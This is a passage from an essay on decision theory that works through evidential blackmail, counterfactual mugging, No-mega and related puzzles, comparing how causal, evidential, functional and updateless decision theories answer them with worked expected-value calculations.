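The first three steps follow from the story. An evidentialist has to resist the fourth or the fifth, and her theory lets her do so. Ahmed (2021), in *Evidential Decision Theory*, recommends thinking about what your decisions reveal instead of what they cause. On that view, a payment that reveals that the house has no termites is worth making, even though it doesn't remove any. A critic who just insists that only effects count is assuming that EDT is wrong.

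He can also point out that the predictor collects about $980 from the average payer and nothing from refusers. If the predictor sends a second letter about the same infestation, and the prediction is again 99% accurate whatever happened the first time, an EDT agent will pay again. The agent will refuse to pay a third time, because by then she is so sure her house is clean that even refusing would leave only a 0.01% chance of termites. But if there is a new risk of termites every year, the predictor can start again each time.

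A commenter on *anthropic uncertainty in the evidential blackmail problem* replies that blackmail is a kind of attack, and that attackers could target the followers of any theory. An attacker who hated CDT agents could make them poorer too. This would be a good defence if the predictor were targeting people who follow EDT, but she only predicts whether you will pay, and treats all payers the same way whatever their reasons. The commenter adds that real people often give in to blackmail, for example by paying a ransom for their computer files, and think they are better off for it. They may be right, but paying a ransom can get the files back, while paying the predictor has no effect on whether you have termites.

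### Which people should you compare?

One-boxers often point out that they end up richer than two-boxers in Newcomb's problem. An evidentialist can make the same point about people who receive the letter, because those who pay lose far less on average than those who refuse. Whether this helps her depends on whether you should compare only people who receive the letter or everyone who might have received it.

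| People compared | Average loss if they pay | Average loss if they refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with or without a letter | $10,980 | $10,000 |
| Everyone with a letter | $1,102 | $500,000 |
| People with a letter and termites | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| People with a letter and no termites | $1,000 | $0 |

Refusers do better than payers among letter-holders with termites, and also among letter-holders without them. Yet payers do much better among letter-holders as a whole. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It happens here because hardly any payers with a letter have termites, whereas half of the refusers with a letter do.

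Each theory has a comparison that favours it. A CDT agent compares people whose houses are in the same condition, an EDT agent compares people who have seen the same letter, and a UDT agent compares everyone who might have received one. The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem. Isaacs and Levinstein describe the two-boxer as replying that, among people who find the same amount in the opaque box, two-boxers always leave with more, and that one-boxers' tendency to find more there is irrelevant.

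Sjölander complains that decision theorists often say one theory does better than another without defining "better". He measures a theory by the average payoff when everyone follows it, and by that measure CDT beats EDT by $980 per person here. An evidentialist could reply that choosing a theory for a whole population is a different decision from responding to a letter you have already opened.

She is right that they are different decisions. But comparing people who got the letter is still a poor way to judge whether to pay, because the predictor chose the recipients partly by the condition of their houses, and chose differently for payers and refusers. A hospital that admits only mild cases will have a lower death rate than one that admits only severe cases, even if its doctors are worse.

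Suppose you persuade a town of 10,000 payers to become refusers. The town still has 100 infested houses, so each person's chance of termites stays at 1% rather than rising to 50%. The town gets 198 letters instead of 9,802 and, because nobody pays, saves about $9.8 million. But if you persuade a town of two-boxers to become one-boxers before Omega makes its predictions, most of them will find a million dollars. So someone who takes one box because one-boxers end up richer can consistently refuse to pay when they get the letter.

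Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, distinguishes doing well because of your opportunities from doing well because of your decisions. He uses the distinction to defend two-boxers, who face worse boxes than one-boxers do. It doesn't help people who pay for the letter, because payers and refusers start with equally good houses. (Wells also constructs a problem in which an EDT agent is certain to end up poorer than a CDT agent. Isaacs and Levinstein object that his two agents have different expectations about what they will do, and so don't face the same problem.)

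### What an evidentialist can say

An EDT agent can agree that refusing is the better plan. Before the letter comes, she would pay up to $980 to sign a contract that made her refuse. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, a 2024 LessWrong post, gives a general argument for this attitude. The post is about other problems, in which you don't know who or when you are, but critics make a similar complaint there. It says that you should commit yourself to the best plan if you can. If you haven't, you should choose the best act given what you now know, because you are no longer in your earlier position and the possibilities that looked open then no longer exist.

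This is a consistent position, and the post concedes that it can't refute someone who believes that choices should be best in advance. But the position is harder to defend here than in Parfit's hitchhiker. Once you are in town, you know that refusing to pay the driver leaves you $1,000 richer, whereas paying after you get the termite letter leaves you $1,000 poorer whether or not you have termites. A CDT agent updates on the letter just as an EDT agent does, but needs no contract to refuse.

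Another reply is that an EDT agent who knows herself well enough won't pay. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that an agent can usually feel the desires that incline her towards an act. He compared them to a tickle. In the case of the parasite that makes people fond of cats, an agent who notices that she likes cats already has evidence of infection. Petting the kitten gives her no further evidence, so she may as well pet it.

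Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this "tickle defence" doesn't help with the letter, because an EDT agent pays even with perfect self-knowledge. They are right if the predictor is infallible, because the letter and a refusal together then imply that you have termites, whatever you know about your desires. Their claim is less clear if the predictor is right only 99% of the time. Suppose she judges you by your character, and you know your character and her method as well as she does. You can then work out how likely she was to expect payment, so your choice adds no evidence about termites. An EDT agent in that position refuses, just as an EDT agent who knows her own category takes both boxes in Neal's version of Newcomb's problem.

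The predictor might instead work by simulating you. Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, argues that not knowing whether you are the simulation makes your reasoning "more updateless". To find out how you would respond, the predictor has to show the simulation a letter whether or not you have termites. If you infer from the letter only that some version of you sees it, you learn nothing about your house, and an EDT agent refuses to pay.

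But you could instead give more weight to a state of the world if more versions of you see the letter in it. With a perfect simulation, your probability of termites is then 0.5% if you pay and 2% if you refuse. That difference is worth about $14,800, so an EDT agent who cares about the real person's money still pays. Whether the simulation stops an EDT agent from paying therefore depends on how you should reason when you don't know which version of yourself you are.

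### Rigging the warning light

Isaacs and Levinstein think the termite letter supports Lewis's charge, but that their own kidnapping case, Torture, is stronger evidence. Torture doesn't require an extraordinary predictor, because John only has to know that he makes the same choice whenever he sees a red light. He also tampers with the signal himself. They regard Newcomb's problem as a poor test of the charge because FDT agents also take one box, but not to get good news.

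In Torture, kidnappers flip a fair coin and torture the agent if it lands tails. In each of two rounds, a light is 90% likely to be red if the coin landed tails and 10% likely if it landed heads. After a red light, an EDT agent pays $1 to make any later light red too. Because he forgets each round, he can't tell whether he rigged the red light he sees, so it is weaker evidence that he will be tortured.

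Isaacs and Levinstein admit that their calculation fails under a principle called the Relevance Limiting Thesis. According to this principle, finding out what is happening to you *now* can change your beliefs about the world only by telling you that it happens at some time. When John sees a red light, all he learns about the coin is that he sees red at least once. The chance of that is 59% whether or not he pays, because he can rig the second light only after the first has already been red. His chance of torture is therefore

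0.495 / 0.59 ≈ 84%

in both cases, where 0.495 is the probability that the coin landed tails and he sees red at least once. An EDT agent who accepts the thesis keeps his dollar.

They say that most philosophers reject the thesis, but they also change the case so that it doesn't matter whether the thesis is true. A second fair coin determines whether the first light is bright and the second dim, or the other way round, so John never has the same experience twice. If he sees a dim red light, he can rule out every possibility that doesn't contain one and update in the ordinary way. His chance of torture is 90% if he doesn't pay and 86.7% if he does. The difference is small, but an EDT agent still pays if avoiding torture is worth more than about $60 to him.

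The kidnappers torture half of the people who pay and half of the people who don't, and payers also lose $1.09 on average. Payers do better only if we count tortures per red light instead of per person. Every 100 payers see 109 red lights, while every 100 non-payers see 100. John's dollar improves the ratio only by adding false alarms. With the termite letter, payers could at least say that they do better than other people who hold one.

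Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to a company that warns you the day before each of your migraines and, for an extra fee, will also send you false warnings at random. Each warning would worry you less, but you would have just as many migraines, so even an EDT agent wouldn't pay the fee. But if she got a warning and couldn't remember whether she had paid, she would be glad to learn that she had. Similarly, John pays now because paying is evidence that he paid before.

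Some philosophers might dismiss the case because they regard forgetting as a failure of rationality. Isaacs and Levinstein offer a version in which John has a twin who is sure to make the same choice, so nobody has to forget anything. The tickle defence doesn't help John either, because the evidence is what he chooses, and no feeling beforehand can replace it.

Ahmed has a different answer to the charge that EDT favours the ostrich. Isaacs and Levinstein report that he distinguishes several meanings of the charge, some of which apply to every standard theory and others not even to EDT. On the meaning he prefers, a theory favours the ostrich if it recommends manipulating your beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes you think everything is wonderful. EDT doesn't recommend the pill, because taking it is no evidence that things are going well. Isaacs and Levinstein accept this,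 but they object to paying for the light whether or not it counts as favouring the ostrich.

A more effective defence is to require that choices be ratifiable, this time by EDT's standards. Suppose John has decided to pay whenever he sees red. He already knows that some of his red lights may be false alarms, so he learns nothing new by handing over this dollar, and he would rather keep it. If he has decided not to pay, he has no reason to change his mind, so only not paying is ratifiable.

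Isaacs and Levinstein grant that requiring ratifiability would plausibly change EDT's answer. They are sceptical of the requirement because it sometimes rules out every option, as it does for the CDT buyer in the Adversarial Offer. Yudkowsky and Soares note that it can also produce a version of EDT that takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Anyone who adopted EDT to get the million would then lose their reason to adopt it.

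## Counterfactual mugging: a payment asked in one outcome and rewarded in another

CDT, FDT and UDT agents all refuse to pay after the termite letter, because paying gets them nothing in any outcome. In counterfactual mugging, agents gain nothing in the outcome where they pay, but being the kind of agent that pays would have earned them a large reward in another outcome. CDT agents refuse again, but UDT agents pay.

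Vladimir Nesov (2009) introduced the problem in *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. Had the coin landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay it $100 on tails. The coin landed tails, and Omega asks you for the $100. The problem is whether to pay.

Nesov rules out the easy reasons for paying. You will never meet Omega again, and paying will have no other effects. You hadn't heard of the game before the toss, so you couldn't have committed to paying. He also supposes that the coin lands tails in almost every branch of a many-worlds universe, so you can't tell yourself that some other version of you is collecting the $10,000.

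The idea is slightly older than Nesov's post. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* found a story by someone called Korff, which the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had reported in 2007. In the story, you travel the roads of ancient Greece and meet either a beggar or a god each day. The god rewards you only if you would have given money to the beggar. Because the meetings repeat, giving could cause later rewards if the gods judge you by your past conduct. Nesov's version rules this out because it has only one meeting.

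Omega asks for money if and only if the coin lands tails, whatever your answer would be. The request therefore raises your probability of tails from 1/2 to 1 and gives you no evidence about yourself. P(tails | request) and P(tails | request, pay) are both 1, so EDT and CDT agents use the same probabilities.

### What paying is worth

Once you have the request, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0. In advance, if Omega never errs, the plan to pay is worth

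0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950,

and the plan to refuse is worth nothing.

Now suppose that Omega predicts correctly with probability q. On heads, it gives the $10,000 to a payer with probability q and to a refuser with probability 1 − q:

Pay: 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × q × $10,000 = $5,000q − $50

Refuse: 0.5 × (1 − q) × $10,000 = $5,000 − $5,000q.

Paying is the better plan when $10,000q is more than $5,050, so q has to be above 50.5%.

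| Omega's accuracy | Plan to pay | Plan to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2,450 | $2,500 |
| 60% | $2,950 | $2,000 |
| 90% | $4,450 | $500 |
| 99% | $4,900 | $50 |

Your chance of being asked to pay is 1/2 whether you plan to pay or refuse, so the first condition for updating and planning to agree holds. The second condition fails because what you receive on heads depends on what you would do on tails.

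Paying is harder to defend here than in Parfit's hitchhiker. A hitchhiker who pays in town is alive, probably because she is someone who pays, but a person who pays Omega has gained nothing from being a payer and never will. If 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers deal with a 99% accurate Omega, and the coin lands tails for half of each group, the payers end up $4,850 ahead of the refusers on average. But among the people Omega asks for money, every refuser is $100 better off than every payer.

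### What the theories recommend

A CDT agent refuses because paying would cause her to lose $100 and bring about nothing good. An EDT agent refuses because, given that the coin landed tails, paying isn't evidence of any gain. Both would have wanted to commit to paying if they had known about the game in time. Nesov imagines a contract with a third party that fines you $1,000 if you refuse Omega. A CDT agent would sign it if Omega hadn't yet made its prediction, and would then pay the $100 to avoid the fine.

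A UDT agent pays without a contract, because paying belongs to the plan worth $4,950.

An FDT agent's choice depends on whether she first updates on the request. In the formula that Yudkowsky and Soares published, she doesn't condition on the request, so the output "pay" is worth $4,950 and she pays. If she sets the probability of tails to 1 before asking what follows from each output, she compares −$100 with $0 and refuses. MacDermott and colleagues describe the original FDT as updatelessness combined with a different notion of causality, and in this problem the updatelessness alone leads her to pay.

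Levinstein and Soares call FDT a successor to Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory. An agent following that earlier theory does update on what it has observed before choosing, and in 2009 Yudkowsky listed counterfactual mugging among the problems he couldn't solve with it.

### The case for paying

Suppose the coin had landed heads, and Omega told you that it would have given you $10,000 but predicted you would refuse to pay on tails. You would wish you were someone who pays. One of Nesov's commenters argues that you should therefore want to be that kind of person before you know the result, and that to be that kind of person, you have to pay when asked.

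Soares and Fallenstein give a more general argument for choosing whole plans. "Do whatever looks best after updating" is itself a plan, so an agent who chooses among plans can always imitate one who updates, while the reverse isn't always possible. Judged in advance, the planner therefore never does worse and sometimes does better. This is correct, but someone who refuses to pay Omega will deny that she should judge her act in advance.

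*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a card game that has the same structure as counterfactual mugging and shows the attraction of planning without a predictor who hands out prizes. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob, who knows exactly how Alice thinks, then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars.

If Alice draws a low card, she is tempted to show it, because she then loses nothing, whereas she loses 25 cents if Bob is left guessing at 50%. But if she is someone who shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a whole dollar whenever she draws one. Her average loss is then 50 cents, compared with 25 cents if she never shows her card. Hiding a low card costs her 25 cents, but being someone who hides low cards saves her 75 cents when she draws a high one. Alice is keeping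 a secret here rather than doing a stranger an odd favour, and most people can see why she would hide even a harmless card to keep it.

Another of Nesov's commenters compares the problem to an everyday case. While you are out, a company comes to your house selling lottery tickets at $100 each. Only two are left, and one wins $10,000. Your neighbour Bob buys one for you, it loses, and he asks you for his $100. Many people would pay him, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But others replied that you have a long friendship with Bob and want him to do you such favours again. You also have no reason to think he would have kept the prize if he had expected you not to pay him back. The comparison therefore gives only weak support for paying Omega.

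### Cohesive decision theory

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, arrived at a similar theory from a debate about agents who can't commit themselves. One problem in that debate is Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one, faster and faster, finishing in two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 unit of utility to her, and each piece is worth its share. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, God expels her from Eden and she loses 10 units.

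Taking one more piece never makes the difference between a finite and an infinite number. So Eve, whether she follows CDT or EDT, takes every piece and ends up at −9. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne argued in 2004 that this is no fault in the standard theories, because Eve would do well if she could bind herself to stop. Meacham objects that this only means she would be fine in some other situation. He agrees that you can't blame a theory for a disaster that no theory could avoid without binding, but he then constructs a theory that avoids this one.

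He calls it cohesive decision theory. A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem you might face, and its value is

CoEU(strategy) = Σ_w ic(w : strategy) × iu(w),

where w runs over possible worlds, ic is your initial credence function (your degrees of belief at the start) and iu is your initial utility function. In the evidential version, ic(w : strategy) is your credence in w conditional on following the strategy. In the causal version, it reflects what following the strategy would bring about. You perform whichever act the best strategy assigns to your present situation.

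This is close to choosing by advance value. If Omega's scheme is credible and the coin is fair on your initial credences, the evidential version prescribes paying. The causal version does too, unless Omega made its prediction before you existed. Meacham stresses that you don't need willpower or an earlier plan, because the theory only prescribes an act, as CDT and EDT do.

Several people asked him why an agent should act on her initial credences rather than her current ones. He answers that anyone who defines "reasonable" as maximising expected utility by current credences is already assuming that his theory is wrong. An agent's current credences still matter, because the strategy can assign different acts to people with different beliefs. He says we should accept the theory to the extent that it gives the intuitively right answers. That standard is fair, but it doesn't clearly support his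 theory here, since handing $100 to Omega strikes many people as plainly wrong.

He has a better example, a baseball bet taken from Arntzenius. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each game against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before you bet, an infallible predictor tells you whether you will win.

An EDT agent bets on the Red Sox whether she hears that she will win or that she will lose, because she prefers to win $2 in the first case and to lose $1 in the second. She therefore loses 70 cents per game on average, whereas someone who always bets on the Yankees gains 70 cents. An evidential version of cohesive decision theory correctly recommends betting on the Yankees, because it compares strategies before the predictor speaks.

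Meacham admits that the theory has counterintuitive results of its own. Suppose an alcoholic would enjoy an evening at the bar if she didn't drink, but expects that she would drink. The theory ranks strategies on the assumption that she will follow them. Her best strategy is to go and stay sober, so the theory recommends going to the bar.

### The case against paying

Someone who refuses to pay Omega can agree with nearly everything so far. She knows that refusers miss out on $10,000 when the coin lands heads, and she would have signed the contract if anyone had offered it in time. But nobody did, and the coin landed tails. If she pays now, she loses $100 and no version of her gets anything in return.

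The wish to be someone who pays doesn't clearly count against her either. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, accepts for the sake of argument that a rational agent who knew about a Newcomb problem in advance would bind herself to take one box. But when the time came, she would be carrying out her plan blindly rather than making a decision. On this view, a plan's advance value is only a reason to bind yourself beforehand, as it is for an EDT agent with the termite letter.

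A plan with a high advance value can also require something terrible. In a variant proposed by one of Nesov's commenters, Omega would have revealed a secret of immense value to humanity if the coin had landed heads, but it landed tails, and Omega asks you to murder 15 people. A few commenters said they would do it. Someone objected that you are more likely to have gone insane than to have met such an Omega, and others replied that this avoided the question. It does avoid the question the thought experiment poses, but in real life it would be an excellent reason to refuse.

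Schwarz argues against such theories in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and he published his criticisms on his blog. In his main example, a blackmailer will ruin you unless you pay her $1. FDT can tell you to refuse because she probably wouldn't have approached you if you were someone who refuses. Schwarz asks, "How is that even relevant?", since she has already approached you and you can no longer choose to be left alone.

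Schwarz thinks FDT is wrong to evaluate an act by what would be the case if FDT recommended it, because the evaluation can then depend on situations in which you never perform the act. In a reply to a commenter, he calls it crazy to judge an option only by its consequences in a situation that you are sure isn't actual. The reward in counterfactual mugging comes in such a situation.

A variant he worked out with a commenter uses smaller sums. On Monday, Alice gives Fred $20 for walking her dog. On Friday, she asks for $9 back. She explains that she had worked out that FDT would tell him to return the $9. This amused her, so she paid him the full $20. Otherwise she would have given him $10. Fred already has the $20 and could keep all of it. An FDT agent still returns the $9, because he associates returning it with ending up with $11 and keeping it with ending up with $10.

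In another of Schwarz's examples, having children would make you miserable, but you have reason to believe that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, you would probably not exist. You prefer a miserable life to none, so FDT recommends having children. A CDT agent doesn't have children and lives happily. Critics replied that the story is incoherent, because your father would have had the same reason only if his father had faced the choice too, and so on back through the generations. Schwarz answered that you only need reason to believe that your father faced the choice and followed FDT.

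### Replies to Schwarz

The blackmail example is less damaging to FDT than it looks, because an FDT agent pays a blackmailer who targets refusers by mistake often enough. If ruin would cost you $1,000,000, paying $1 is the better plan when the blackmailer makes that mistake more than once in a million times. When a commenter raised this point, Schwarz agreed that FDT may recommend paying, depending on how fallible the blackmailer is. But he needs only one possible blackmailer who is accurate enough for FDT to recommend refusing, and he can stipulate one in a thought experiment.

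Defenders of FDT also say that its followers end up better off. Schwarz concedes that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but he prefers to judge a theory by its results in each decision problem, however the problem came about. By that test, refusing Omega leaves you $100 better off, because the problem begins when Omega asks for the $100. Schwarz admits that he can't prove his test is the right one, but the defenders can't prove theirs is either, so comparing payoffs doesn't settle whether you should pay.

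Schwarz offers an explanation of why refusing blackmail seems sensible. A CDT agent with enough pride would rather be ruined than give in, so blackmailers leave her alone. We could have evolved such feelings without evolving a new decision theory. This explanation works well for blackmail and for Parfit's hitchhiker, where gratitude or honesty would make you pay. Such feelings give you less reason to pay Omega, because you have promised Omega nothing and it has done nothing for you.

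### No-mega

Even if you should follow the best advance plan, that plan might be to refuse. A comment on Nesov's post introduces No-mega, who is as honest as Omega and predicts equally well. No-mega doesn't give you a choice. It works out what you would have done if you had never met No-mega and Omega had asked you for $100, then gives you $10,000 if you would have refused and nothing if you would have paid.

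Let w be your prior probability that Omega runs its scheme and n your prior probability that No-mega runs its own. With perfect predictors, the two plans are worth

Pay: w × $4,950

Refuse: n × $10,000.

Paying is the better plan only if w is more than 2.02 times n. The factor is about two because No-mega pays refusers without tossing a coin. If No-mega tossed one and paid refusers only on heads, the plan to refuse would be worth n × $5,000, and w would have to exceed n by only about 1%.

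Another commenter puts the two predictors in a magic box. When you open it, No-mega comes out with probability p, and otherwise Omega does. With a reward of 10 and a payment of 1, you should plan to pay Omega only if p is below 9/29, or about 31%. With Nesov's amounts, the threshold is about 33%.

Schwarz describes a similar predictor in a problem he calls Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same as in Newcomb's problem, but a demon puts the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it expects that you would take both boxes in the original problem. Everybody takes both boxes here, so people who would take one box in the original leave with $1,000, and people who would take both leave with $1,001,000. Schwarz sees no reason to think his demon is more far-fetched or less fair than Nozick's predictor. He concludes that we can't say which disposition is more profitable without more information about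 the world.

A reader of Schwarz replied that we do have more information, because people reward those they expect to be trustworthy all the time, whereas demons who punish trustworthiness are rare. Schwarz answered that real people also care about integrity and reputation, so their dealings with each other may not be Newcomb problems. The reader's point is still a good reason to pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. It is a weaker reason to pay Omega, because few people reward you for what you would have done if a coin had landed the other way.

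### How far back the prior should reach

One commenter objected that once Omega appears in front of you, the probability that it exists is about 1, while No-mega, which hasn't appeared, is as unlikely as before. Another replied that a UDT agent isn't supposed to update. If you can use Omega's arrival to dismiss No-mega, you need a reason why you can't also use the result of the toss to dismiss heads.

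No-mega also rewards you for what you would have done if Omega had asked, so your response to Omega affects your income even in worlds where Omega doesn't exist. One commenter had based an argument on the assumption that your response couldn't affect your income in those worlds, and withdrew it after noticing the mistake.

The value of paying therefore depends on which facts you treat as settled when you rank the plans.

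| What you treat as known | Value of paying minus value of refusing |
|---|---|
| Omega's scheme and the result of the toss | −$100 |
| Omega's scheme but not the result | $4,950 |
| Neither | $4,950w − $10,000n |

People who say that UDT tells you to pay are using the second row. But in Nesov's story, you learn about the scheme and the result at the same time, so you were never in the position that row describes and have no earlier opinion from it to be faithful to.

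Defenders of the second row reply that you should consider only the predictors described in the thought experiment, because no problem of this kind can be solved if you have to allow for every other possible predictor. They also say that unmentioned predictors roughly cancel out, because for every No-mega you can imagine another predictor who rewards payers. The first reply is reasonable if you want to know what follows from Nesov's story. The second needs an argument that the two kinds of predictor are about equally likely, and it isn't clear what that argument would be.

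You can avoid much of the difficulty if Omega is a familiar part of your world. Suppose it has made such offers to many people for years and has always kept its word. You could then have planned your response before the toss, with good reason to make w much larger than n. One commenter found that imagining such a world made the high-stakes versions much less uncomfortable.

Meacham considers three starting points for someone who wants to go further back: the first credences you ever had, which he finds arbitrary; the credences you ought to have with no evidence, which he prefers; and the initial credences of an ideal person in your situation. *Embedded Agency* notes that all such proposals face a limit, since UDT makes sense only if your earlier self can foresee every situation. Going further back makes your starting point less arbitrary but makes it harder to say what w and n are.

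### The counterfactual prisoner's dilemma

In Nesov's problem, payers lose money when the coin lands tails. Two LessWrong users, Chris Leong and cousin_it, independently devised a version in which payers come out ahead whichever way it lands. *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* restates this version, in which Omega tosses a coin, tells you the result and asks you for $100 either way. It then gives you $10,000 if it predicted that you would have paid had the coin landed the other way.

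| Plan | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails | Advance value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay only on tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Refuse on both | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The third row has the same payoffs as paying in Nesov's problem, and the second row has those payoffs with heads and tails swapped. So the game combines two counterfactual muggings. Someone who refuses each of them because its reward lies in an outcome that didn't happen gets nothing, when she could have had a guaranteed $9,900.

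It is called a prisoner's dilemma because refusing leaves you $100 better off whichever way the coin lands, regardless of what you would have done had it landed the other way. A CDT agent therefore refuses and gets nothing.

The newer version in *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma* replaces the reward with a threat. Omega tosses a coin, predicts what you would have done if it had landed the other way, and seals the prediction in an envelope. It then explains all this, tells you how the coin landed, and asks you for $1. After you decide, it opens the envelope and does $1,000,000 worth of damage to you if it predicted that you would have refused.

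Counterfactual mugging challenges consequentialism in the economists' sense, the principle that you should ignore events that didn't happen. One commenter defended the principle, saying he would refuse to pay because he didn't care about a result that doesn't exist. Another pointed out that Omega would then have correctly predicted his refusal, and would do him $1,000,000 worth of damage in the outcome that did happen.

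This only partly supports paying in the original problem. It shows that you can't ignore what you would have done on the other result, because Omega may already have acted on its prediction of it. But you can take that into account and still care only about the outcome you are in. Suppose the coin lands heads and you expect to respond the same way to either result. Paying is then strong evidence that Omega predicted you would have paid on tails, and that you will get $10,000 now. An EDT agent who sees it this way pays, just as she takes one box in Newcomb's problem. In Nesov's original problem, paying would get her nothing, so she can consistently pay in this version and refuse in his.

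Making the two requests different, for example $100 on heads and $200 on tails, strengthens the argument. You can then be less sure that your response to one is evidence about your response to the other, and it becomes more natural to choose a plan for both. Payers still finish $9,900 or $9,800 ahead, but they gain in the outcome that actually occurs, unlike the person who pays Omega in the original problem.

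### A mathematical fact in place of the coin

In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, also from 2009, Nesov replaces the coin with a digit of pi. Omega says the 10,000th decimal digit is 8 and, because 8 is even, asks you for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided you would have paid on an even digit. Before Omega told you the digit, you would presumably have thought odd and even equally likely, so the advance value of paying is again $4,950.

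Nesov thinks you should treat not knowing the digit the same way as not knowing how the coin would land, because in both cases you didn't know the answer when it would have been useful to have a plan. He wants to undermine the intuition you may have that the coin could have landed heads but the digit could never have been odd.

Omega's prediction is harder to define. The 10,001st digit is 5, so if Omega uses that one, it has to work out what you would do if an odd digit were even. Nesov suggests that Omega takes your decision procedure, replaces the part that calculates whether the digit is even with the answer "even", and runs the rest. A commenter asked how this would work for the question of whether 1 is even, which affects almost everything else you know about arithmetic, and concluded that there is no objective answer to what you would do if 1 were even. Omega can still determine objectively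 what you would do if it *told* you that a digit was even, by giving your procedure that input and seeing what happens.

This only works if you take Omega's word for it. In a later discussion, *Should logical probabilities be updateless too*, one commenter supposes that you check the digit yourself before paying. If the digit is odd, your check will show that, and it is then unclear what it would mean for you to have checked and found it even. Schwarz raises a related worry about FDT, which asks what would be true if a mathematical function had a different output than it really has. In ordinary mathematics, you can derive anything from a false mathematical statement, including both that the box is full and that it is empty.

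*Should logical probabilities be updateless too* also shows how demanding the plan is. Suppose you now think the millionth digit of pi is equally likely to be even or odd, and decide that you would pay. You must then still pay after seeing a proof that the digit is even, when the request looks like a demand for money because 2 + 2 = 4. One commenter replies that nobody would have made such a plan about a fact like 1 = 1, because they would already have known the answer. On that view, you should rank plans from a position in which you really didn't know the answer.

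If Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin, it also matters how Omega chose the question. The result of a fair coin toss can't depend on Omega's motives, because Omega settled its scheme before the toss. But the digits of pi were already fixed when Omega thought of the game. As a commenter on Nesov's post pointed out, an Omega who knew the 10,000th digit could reliably make money by picking questions whose answers require you to pay. Nesov replied that his Omega decides to run the game without regard to the answer.

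Omega may know the answer as long as it doesn't choose the question because of it. In the later discussion, one participant imagines that Omega tosses a coin to decide whether an odd or an even digit will win, which makes the game as fair as the original. Another suggests that Omega picks the 10^10th digit because people have ten fingers, and rewards you if it is 0, 2 or 5 because of the positions of certain letters in the alphabet. The first participant would treat that as a 30% chance, if he could verify that Omega had no other reason. With Nesov's sums, the plan to pay would then be worth

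0.3 × $10,000 − 0.7 × $100 = $2,930.

Suppose you aren't sure. With probability r, Omega chose the question without regard to the answer, and otherwise it chose one that was certain to cost you money. If a fair question has an even chance of going your way, the plan to pay is worth

r × $4,950 − (1 − r) × $100,

which is positive when r is above about 2%. The request is itself some evidence of rigging, because a rigged question always leads to a request and a fair one does so only half the time. If r is 50%, the probability that the question was fair falls to 1/3 once Omega asks. A UDT agent ignores this drop and uses the original r.

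For an obscure digit of pi, you might well put r above 2%. If Omega asks you to pay because 2 + 2 = 4, it is hard to believe that Omega chose the question without regard to the answer, so even a UDT agent would have good reason to refuse.

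## The unreliable calculator: deciding for a situation that did not occur

When counterfactual mugging uses a digit of pi, you learn the digit from Omega or from a proof. In Counterfactual Calculation, a problem Nesov posted on LessWrong in 2011, you learn a mathematical fact from a machine that sometimes makes mistakes. Omega then asks you what to write on a test sheet instead of asking you for money.

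The test asks whether Q is even, where Q is a formula with a whole-number value. The formula is too complicated for you to evaluate, and you have no reason to think that even is more likely than odd. You type it into an old calculator, which is right 99% of the time and errs at random. The display shows "even", so you write "even" on your sheet.

Omega then asks you to consider the situation in which you typed the same formula on the same occasion, but the calculator showed "odd". In that situation, Omega will write the final answer you give it now on the test sheet, ignoring whatever you would have written there yourself. Should you say "even" or "odd"?

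### Two answers

The obvious answer is "even". You are 99% sure that Q is even, and Q is the same formula in both situations, so if it is even in one, it is even in the other. If you are right, the calculator that showed "odd" made a mistake, which you can now correct. One commenter gave this argument and asked what was wrong with it.

A UDT agent says "odd". Before you use the calculator, there are four possible cases:

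| | Calculator shows "even" | Calculator shows "odd" |
|---|---|---|
| Q is even | 49.5% | 0.5% |
| Q is odd | 0.5% | 49.5% |

Suppose Omega asks its question only when the calculator shows "even". When the calculator shows "odd", Omega works out what you would have ordered and writes that. If your plan is to order "even", the sheet says "even" in all four cases, so it is right only if Q is even:

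Order "even": 0.495 + 0.005 = 0.5.

If your plan is to order "odd", the sheet always agrees with the display, so it is right whenever the calculator is:

Order "odd": 0.495 + 0.495 = 0.99.

If you plan to correct the other sheet, the calculator doesn't help you, since you would do equally well by always writing "even".

Will Sawin, another commenter, explained the result by pointing out that your order makes a difference only when the calculator shows "odd". This happens 99% of the time if Q is odd and 1% of the time if Q is even. Your order therefore matters mostly when Q is odd, so you should give the answer that is right in those cases. Your reading is still good evidence that Q is even, but if Q is even, your order will rarely make a difference.

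You could also combine the two approaches by updating on your reading and then allowing for how often your order would take effect. Q has a 99% chance of being even, in which case your order applies in 1% of possible worlds, and a 1% chance of being odd, in which case it applies in 99% of them. The table shows the expected gain and loss from ordering "even" instead of "odd".

| What you multiply | Gain if Q is even | Loss if Q is odd |
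|---|---|---|
| Updated probability of Q's parity only | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Updated probability × share of worlds affected | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Prior probability × share of worlds affected | 0.005 | 0.495 |

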